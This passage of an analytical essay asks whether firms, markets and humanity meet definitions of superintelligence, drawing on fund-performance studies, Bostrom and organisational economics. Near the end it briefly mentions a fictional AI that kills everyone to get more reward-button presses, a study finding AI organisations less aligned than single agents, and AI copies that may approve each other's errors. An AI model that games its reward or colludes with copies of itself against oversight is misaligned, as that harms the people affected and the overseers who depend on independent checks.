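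The improbability of Buffett's record is a different quantity from the wealth he gained. Suppose someone predicts 1,000 coin tosses and gets 600 right. The chance of doing at least this well by guessing is about 1 in 7 billion, or 33 bits. If she staked 20 per cent of her money on each toss, she would gain 29 bits of wealth, but if she staked 2 per cent on the same predictions, she would gain only 5.5 bits. Even after allowing for 10,000 people making predictions, about 20 bits of improbability would remain, so we could be practically certain that she wasn't guessing.

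Buffett may be like the cautious bettor, but his final wealth alone doesn't rule out luck, since up to 71 of 10,000 investors taking fair gambles could have multiplied their relative wealth by 140. A few bytes of extra growth could come from a few huge gambles or from many separate decisions, most of which turned out well, so we need to know which it was to judge how improbable his record is.

### Percentage return or dollars?

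Bits of growth and percentage returns both ignore how much money a fund manages. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, think this is a mistake. A manager who beats the benchmark by 10 per cent on $1 million adds $100,000 a year. One who beats it by 1 per cent on $10 billion adds $100 million. They propose measuring skill by value added instead:

> value added = size of the fund × (return before fees − return of the benchmark)

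Peter Lynch, who managed Fidelity's Magellan fund, beat the benchmark by 2 per cent a month in his first five years, on about $40 million. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2 per cent a month, but on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. The value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, although the fall in his percentage advantage, taken alone, might suggest that his early success had been luck.

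Berk and van Binsbergen find that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year and that differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. About half of the $3.2 million comes from giving investors a more diversified portfolio than they could otherwise have bought, which leaves about $1.6 million from picking shares and timing the market. The average fund in Fama and French's study had $648 million, so $1.6 million would be an advantage of roughly 0.25 per cent a year. Fama and French found no average advantage before fees, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect that small.

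Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain why returns might shrink as a fund grows. A manager has a limited number of good ideas, and large purchases push up the price of the shares the fund is buying. When a fund does well, investors conclude that its manager is skilled and give it more money. They keep adding money until they no longer expect the fund to beat the index after fees.

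Suppose two managers charge a fee of 1 per cent. Anna would beat the index by 5 per cent on a very small fund and Ben by 10 per cent. For each of them, every extra billion dollars of active investment takes 1 percentage point off the return on all the actively invested money. Each invests actively up to the most profitable amount and puts the rest in the index:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested actively | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
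| Total size of the fund | $6.25 billion | $25 billion |
| Value added in a year | $62.5 million | $250 million |
| Advantage over the index before fees | 1% | 1% |
| Advantage over the index after fees | 0% | 0% |

Ben's ideas are twice as good and he adds four times as much value, yet the two funds have the same percentage returns. Dividing the result by the capital hides this difference. Hanson objected to dividing optimisation power by resources for the same reason.

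The evidence for this model is mixed. Berk and Green estimated that the data were consistent with 80 per cent of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. Fama and French reply that most funds fall short of the index after fees, whereas the model predicts that they will match it. They add that the model's investors all beat the market on average before costs, which equilibrium accounting rules out for active investors as a whole. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model is also wrong about funds that are not at their best size.

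Reuter and Zitzewitz, in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, tested the effect of size by comparing funds with almost identical past returns that fell just above or below a cut-off in Morningstar's ratings. The higher rating attracted more money, but they found little evidence that the extra money reduced later returns.

But a fund's returns must shrink once it grows large enough. A fund that started with $100 million and reinvested everything at 66 per cent a year would have about $670 trillion after 31 years, more than all the private wealth in the world. Medallion pays out its profits instead of reinvesting them all. Its 0.6 bits a year therefore apply only to a limited amount of money, and we should not expect the same rate on a trillion dollars.

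### Skill at one task

Most funds have little advantage once we control for capital. They employ clever people and manage large sums, but before fees they do about as well as an index fund. If we judged them by total profits, as people often judge companies, nearly all of them would look formidable in a rising market. The Medallion fund is an exception, because its advantage is far too large for capital, borrowing or luck to explain. At least one organisation therefore does much better at a difficult mental task than other organisations with more money.

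We can infer little about Medallion's general intelligence from its returns. Nobody has shown that large organisations have a general factor like the one in people's test scores, and the evidence for one in small groups is disputed. We also picked Medallion out of thousands of funds because of its returns, so we have no reason to expect it to be exceptional at anything else.

Medallion's skill doesn't fully carry over even to other funds at the same firm. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) quotes the New Yorker's remark that Renaissance's other, bigger funds have done less well, and notes that Simons agrees. Those funds pursue the same goal but have to invest much more money profitably.

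Frequent trading is also an unusually good task to learn from. A fund that makes thousands of small trades soon finds out which of its methods work, and it can drop the rest before they lose much money. A car company that builds a factory makes one large bet and waits years for the result.

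## Whether collectives meet the definitions of superintelligence

Medallion is far better than its rivals at one task, but Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence requires performance far above the human level in virtually all domains. Humanity as a whole comes closer to this than any fund or firm. It has sequenced genomes and put people on the Moon, which no individual could have done. But in poetry or conversation, humanity does only as well as its best poet or talker. A market is further from the definition than a firm, because it produces only prices and trades, while the goods sold in it are made by others.

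Bostrom also describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, which he calls speed, quality and collective superintelligence.

### Speed

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a computer emulation of a brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If we suppose that a person needs 10 hours for a book and four years for a thesis, a company of 10,000 people compares with it like this:

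| | Emulation | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Read one book | 3.6 seconds | 10 hours |
| Read 10,000 books | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Write one thesis | 3.5 hours | 4 years |
| Write 10,000 theses | 4 years | 4 years |

The company keeps up only when there are 10,000 separate jobs to do. Its staff could read a book in seconds by taking a few lines each, but nobody would have read the whole book. AISafety.info likewise notes in *Are corporations superintelligent?* that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute.

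*Superintelligence 5*, a post for a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates why organisations tend to be slower than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops, an employee can react as quickly as anyone else would. But Target as an organisation does no extra thinking at that moment, because it contributed earlier by hiring the employee and writing the procedures, perhaps over months or years.

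Share prices can respond to news in a fraction of a second, largely because traders use computers, but a market can do little else at that speed. Humanity as a whole acts more slowly than most firms. For example, chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to limit them.

### Quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A thousand chimpanzees couldn't prove a theorem, however well organised they were.

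AISafety.info argues that companies lack this kind of superiority, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. That seems right, though nobody can test it. Einstein also depended on a collective, which fed him and taught him mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that he could not have derived the theory if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with every relevant book to hand. Even with that support, the hardest step still had to be within the capacity of one human mind.

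A commenter on AISafety.info's article thinks that a sufficiently clever organisation of human minds could imitate a deeper mind. This is possible in principle, since brains can understand things that none of their neurons understand. The nearest thing to an example is the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it, over many thousands of pages, and perhaps nobody has ever understood all of it. But each part was within the reach of a good mathematician, so the proof is better evidence of what people can do with a divisible task than of a deeper mind. In experiments on tasks that can't be divided, groups rarely do much better than their best member.

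### Collective superintelligence and its moving threshold

A collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including current collectives, across many very general domains. No present firm or market can meet this condition, and neither can humanity, because it would have to outperform itself. Bostrom sets the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and accepts that humanity today is close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small hunter-gatherer bands.

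This makes it true by definition that today's organisations are not collective superintelligences, so we learn nothing from it about what they can do. A participant in the reading group objected that such a threshold is a weak basis for an argument, because if something special happens once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. But if an AI could do everything that a broadly capable firm of 10,000 people does, equally well, the AI would count as superintelligent because it is compared with a single human, while the firm would not because it is compared with every other collective.

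Another participant replied that Bostrom is mainly interested in a system that could outcompete the whole human race. Walmart and South Korea have more general abilities and more optimisation power than any person, but neither is about to become invincible. That is probably why Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for something new. If so, the important threshold is the ability to overpower everybody else, and one could apply it to both AIs and organisations, however many parts they have.

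Genewein and colleagues set a single threshold for this reason. They use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times as fast. Fixing the date stops the threshold from rising whenever people get better tools. It also prevents humans from passing any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

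A firm with 30,000 experts would have to do in one year what its hypothetical rival does in ten. Even with perfect coordination, it could do this only if technology since 2010 had made its staff ten times as productive. Technology has done so for some tasks. For example, the AI system AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein structure that might once have taken a laboratory years to determine. But most tasks, such as negotiating a peace treaty, have not sped up nearly as much. Humanity could assign far more people to a problem than any firm could, but many problems can't be divided among that many people.

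Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of humans would make virtually no difference to its performance. They reject this definition partly because it sets the bar even higher. Any firm that gains from hiring more people would fail it. Yet they later describe human intelligence as combining into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", a looser use of the word that contradicts their own threshold.

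### Errors that an outsider can predict

Yudkowsky's tests compare a system with a particular observer rather than with the average human. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls a system *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you would have no reason to expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too high, because it could have made any correction you can think of. A system is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy always serves its preferences at least as well as any you can think of. Both definitions apply within a domain. A good chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, since any move that looks like a blunder to that player almost certainly isn't one.

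The share price of a large company roughly passes the epistemic test, for the same reason that index funds are hard to beat. The company's managers can still fail both tests. Arbital cites the common case of a share price that jumps when a company dismisses its chief executive. Many investors may have known for years that the chief executive was a bad choice.

A company's share price can be right even while the company keeps a bad chief executive. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion under its present chief executive and would be worth $11 billion under a better one, and investors see a 20 per cent chance of a change. The shares are then worth $10.2 billion, and they rise by about 8 per cent if the board replaces her. Nobody can make money just from knowing that she is bad, because the price already reflects it. An investor could buy the whole company and replace her, but buyers usually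 have to offer well above the market price. At 25 per cent above it, they would pay $12.75 billion for a company worth $11 billion. An investor with a 5 per cent stake who campaigned successfully for her removal would gain $40 million, so the company may keep her if a campaign would cost more than that.

The test for instrumental efficiency doesn't apply to a market, because a market has no strategy to evaluate. Arbital observes that nobody knows how to get the best possible nuclear plant design by spending a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market. Humanity has no agreed preference ordering, so the test doesn't apply to it either.

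A commenter there offered a proof that a superintelligence must be epistemically efficient. It would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than humans at finding its own biases, so no human could find one that remained. Firms break the first assumption. An engineer may know that her company's delivery dates are always too optimistic, while the managers who announce the dates don't ask her or don't want to know. Arbital suggests that few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on such questions, because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

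Most of the evidence that companies make obvious mistakes comes from stories told afterwards, when almost any failure looks obvious. A stricter test would collect outsiders' criticisms before the outcomes are known and count how often they were right. I expect companies would fail that test too, but perhaps less badly than the stories suggest.

An unsigned comment on Arbital makes the more basic objection that being smarter in every way is enough for many interesting consequences, but hardly any of them require it. An AI could transform the economy, or be very hard to control, while still making some errors that people can predict. The reply was that efficiency plausibly results from enough cognitive power, and that it separates important superintelligences from much weaker things such as companies. Both points are reasonable. The fact that firms fail the tests is good evidence that they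 fall short of a strong form of superintelligence, but it doesn't show how powerful or dangerous they are.

### Do organisations already improve their own intelligence?

The strongest case for taking organisations seriously as superintelligences is that their intelligence might grow explosively. Many people expect this of a sufficiently intelligent AI, because it would redesign itself and so become better at redesigning itself. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* points out that organisations already do something similar when they raise money, buy computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research. A member of the Bostrom reading group made the same point, noting that software appears nowhere in the usual argument for an intelligence explosion. Anyone who expects an explosion from AIs but not from companies has to explain the difference.

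Commenters answered with evidence of diminishing returns from the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that cities become more productive per person as they grow, while companies make less profit per employee. But profit per employee can fall even when a business improves. If a consultant who earns $200,000 a year hires a driver for $40,000 and the driver's help brings in another $50,000, her profit rises to $210,000, but profit per person falls from $200,000 to $105,000.

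Diminishing returns also don't prevent rapid progress. One of the same commenters thought humanity had done extraordinarily well despite facing them for centuries. An explosion depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If an organisation becomes 10 per cent more capable and uses this to gain another 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, it ends up only about 21 per cent more capable than when it began. If every round adds 10 per cent, it is nearly seven times as capable after 20 rounds.

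Science may be closer to the case where the gains shrink. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what others discover. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. Many laboratories could have done the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require stacking several such sheets without a flaw.

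If organisation is the bottleneck, a better-organised scientific community could advance enormously faster with the same people, but not if the problems are getting harder. The lists don't establish which explanation is right, because the people who compile them may pick a similar number of advances from each period regardless of how many there were.

The short lives of companies are another reason to doubt that they improve themselves for long. But when a company fails, other companies hire its staff and buy its patents, so much of what it learned survives. This makes self-improvement more plausible for the economy as a whole than for any one company.

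Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can repeatedly improve itself: changing the basic design of its minds, accumulating knowledge and tools, or dividing labour so that specialists free up resources for further specialisation. Human organisations do the last two, which probably account for most of the difference between us and our ancestors of 20,000 years ago. But, as Sotala pointed out, organisations can't redesign their members' minds, and according to Arbital, their attempts at something similar tend to end in bureaucracy.

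Companies that develop AI are a partial exception, since they can redesign the systems that do some of their work. Genewein and colleagues think today's models already speed up AI research to some degree. The 2012 argument is therefore stronger for these companies now than it was for any company at the time. They still have to wait for experiments and new chips, and they may not be able to evaluate improvements as fast as their models produce them.

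### Are markets superintelligent?

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a 2024 post, argues that markets are superintelligent. It defines "superintelligent" as more intelligent than unorganised humans and measures intelligence by the production of goods and services. Humanity would produce much less without markets, so they meet this definition. The post also argues that markets improve exponentially, because world output does, that they are hard to align with human interests, and that they are black boxes. For example, nobody knows everyone who helped to make a pencil, from the loggers to the graphite miners. People fear AI for these four properties, but humanity has lived with markets for centuries, so the post concludes that the properties aren't enough to make something a threat to human survival.

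Comparing a collective with unorganised people is a very easy test, which even two people carrying a sofa together would pass. Output is also a poor measure of intelligence, because adding people and machines can be enough to increase it.

One commenter compared a market of 15 cats with a single human brain, which by the commenter's figures has as many connections between neurons as all the cats together. If the cats could trade through chutes in the walls, each might specialise and all might be better off, but they would never learn abstract mathematics, because trade passes too little information between them to combine 15 small minds into one large one. Human traders can also talk and write, so the comparison exaggerates the limits of markets, but it shows why increasing output isn't the same as creating a greater intelligence.

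The post's argument about safety is better than its argument about intelligence. If markets share the four properties, then those properties alone don't guarantee disaster, and anyone who fears AI has to name a further difference. One obvious difference is that AI is more of a black box. Somebody understands each step in making a pencil, even if nobody understands them all, whereas researchers often can't explain a single step inside a neural network. Markets also depend on people as buyers, sellers and workers, so there has so far been little economic incentive to get rid of humanity.

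### Firms staffed by AI

If AI systems replaced a firm's employees, some of the limits on its intelligence would disappear. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimates that the components of digital minds could run about ten million times as fast as neurons and exchange signals about two million times as fast. The minds themselves wouldn't necessarily speed up that much, but even a hundredfold gain would remove the usual delay in a large company's decisions. But a drug company with very fast chemists would still have to wait years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

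Copying would make expertise cheap for AI firms. A human firm that wants 10,000 more tax lawyers has to find people who each trained for years, while an AI firm could train one AI lawyer and copy it, along with its memories. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by three quarters every year. If this continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. More capable models might need much more computing, which would offset some of the saving. Copies also share blind spots, so 10,000 identical AI lawyers may all overlook the same clause. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether groups of near-identical models can gain much from working together.

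Communication limits the size of human firms. A chief executive who spent five minutes with each of 100,000 employees would need about four working years. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. Ten thousand copies of it could finish the conversations in 50 minutes, but combining their 10,000 sets of notes into one decision may be harder than holding the conversations.

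*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that groups of AI agents are efficient only if the gains from specialisation, diversity, parallel work and checking outweigh the effort of giving each agent the context it needs. Human firms face much the same condition, though the effort may be far smaller for AI agents. More communication channels don't automatically help. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes a simulated consultancy in which AI managers, specialists and interns exchange emails. Changing how many colleagues each agent could write to had little effect on the scores of the firm's proposals.

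Conflicts of interest might also diminish, because copies with the same goal would have no reason to fight over promotions or hide bad news to protect their jobs. But a shared goal benefits the owners only if it is the right goal, and an organisation of such copies may have no employee who objects to a wrong one. The study of the simulated consultancy found that AI organisations were more effective than single agents but less aligned with human values.

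AI could also change which decisions firms make centrally. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because no single mind can have all the relevant local knowledge, such as which lorry is half empty today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can use, and can process far more of that data than a human manager could.

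The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can specify, and they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Ownership matters because it determines what each person could produce without the others' cooperation, and therefore how much they gain from effort.

Suppose a manager's extra effort adds 1 unit of value when she works with headquarters using only her own café. If headquarters can coordinate both cafés, the same effort adds λ units. If she works alone in a café she owns, it adds α. The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/6 to what she adds alongside headquarters and 1/2 to what she adds alone. (The term for all three people working together has the same form under either arrangement.) Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when:

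> λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α

If she could achieve 20 per cent as much alone, coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 1.6. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive under central ownership, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. Central ownership can also be better when the condition isn't met.

In Hayek's case, only the local managers know what their customers like, so headquarters can't use the second café without the second manager, and the benefit of owning both disappears. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that the managers should then own the cafés. Once AI makes the managers' knowledge transferable, the argument for central ownership returns. The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely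 consistent with this, but they also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation.

This is a theory about ownership, and larger firms are not necessarily more intelligent. A firm that absorbed its competitors would duplicate less work but lose the variety of independent attempts that Alchian considered the main source of economic success. The model also assumes that managers need an incentive to work hard. If the managers were AI systems that headquarters owned along with the cafés, that reason for local ownership would mostly disappear.

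Some researchers expect general intelligence to appear first in groups. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AI systems with complementary skills might together form a "patchwork" that can do everything a human can, even though no single system can. These systems might staff an automated company or trade in a market. Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence.

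They may be right, but speed and numbers have different effects. Extra copies add throughput, as extra employees do, and experiments so far show that teams of AI agents often do no better than one agent using the same amount of computation. Speed would give each system thousands of years of thinking time, but an average physicist might not have found general relativity even with that long. An automated firm would therefore be most likely to qualify if its members were also better thinkers than humans. Each member might then already be superintelligent, and the firm would only add to what they could do.

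### What follows from the label

Some people have argued that machine superintelligence must be manageable because firms are superintelligent and we manage them. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning "precedented therefore harmless". But we can manage firms largely because they consist of people. Directors would die along with everyone else if their firm converted the planet into paperclips. Managers fear prison and disgrace, and each firm faces governments and rivals whose members think as fast as its own. A machine superintelligence might have none of these restraints.

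The premise that we manage firms well is also doubtful. Tobacco companies sell products that kill several million people a year, and they have kept selling them for decades after the evidence of harm became overwhelming. This record gives little reason to think we could manage a machine that had similar motives but could plan better and copy itself.

Others conclude the opposite, that firms are the real danger. The 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* begins with a fictional AI that people reward by pressing a button. The AI kills everyone to get more presses. According to the passage quoted in *The singularity already happened*, the essay then argues that we already live with something similar in firms that maximise profit. It argues that these firms have done the world a lot of good, but that they harm people in important cases and are very good at getting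 what they need.

Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that companies and superintelligent machines would be alike in some ways. For instance, Facebook's employees know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objects to treating the likeness as evidence that AI isn't dangerous. That would be like arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant on Earth because stars are the real fusion power plants.

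Alexander aimed this at Chiang, but several commenters thought he had misread Chiang, who was writing about capitalism and didn't need a view on whether AI was dangerous. That defence is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that "firms are the *real* danger". That claim requires comparing the likely harm from firms with the likely harm from AI, and calling both superintelligent doesn't help with the comparison.

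The two dangers may also be connected. One commenter observed that the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies pursuing money, so making companies behave better could make AI safer. This is a good reason for people who worry about AI to care about corporate incentives, and it holds even if companies are not very intelligent.

The analogy between organisations and AI may be more useful as a source of methods. The unsigned comment on Arbital proposes asking how to align organisations with human values. It expects that many solutions for AI would also work for organisations, and that a good solution for organisations would be worth trying on AI. Companies already use audits and require two people to approve large payments. These methods work partly because the people involved have different interests and make different mistakes. An AI system that audits accounts prepared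 by a copy of itself may approve the copy's errors.
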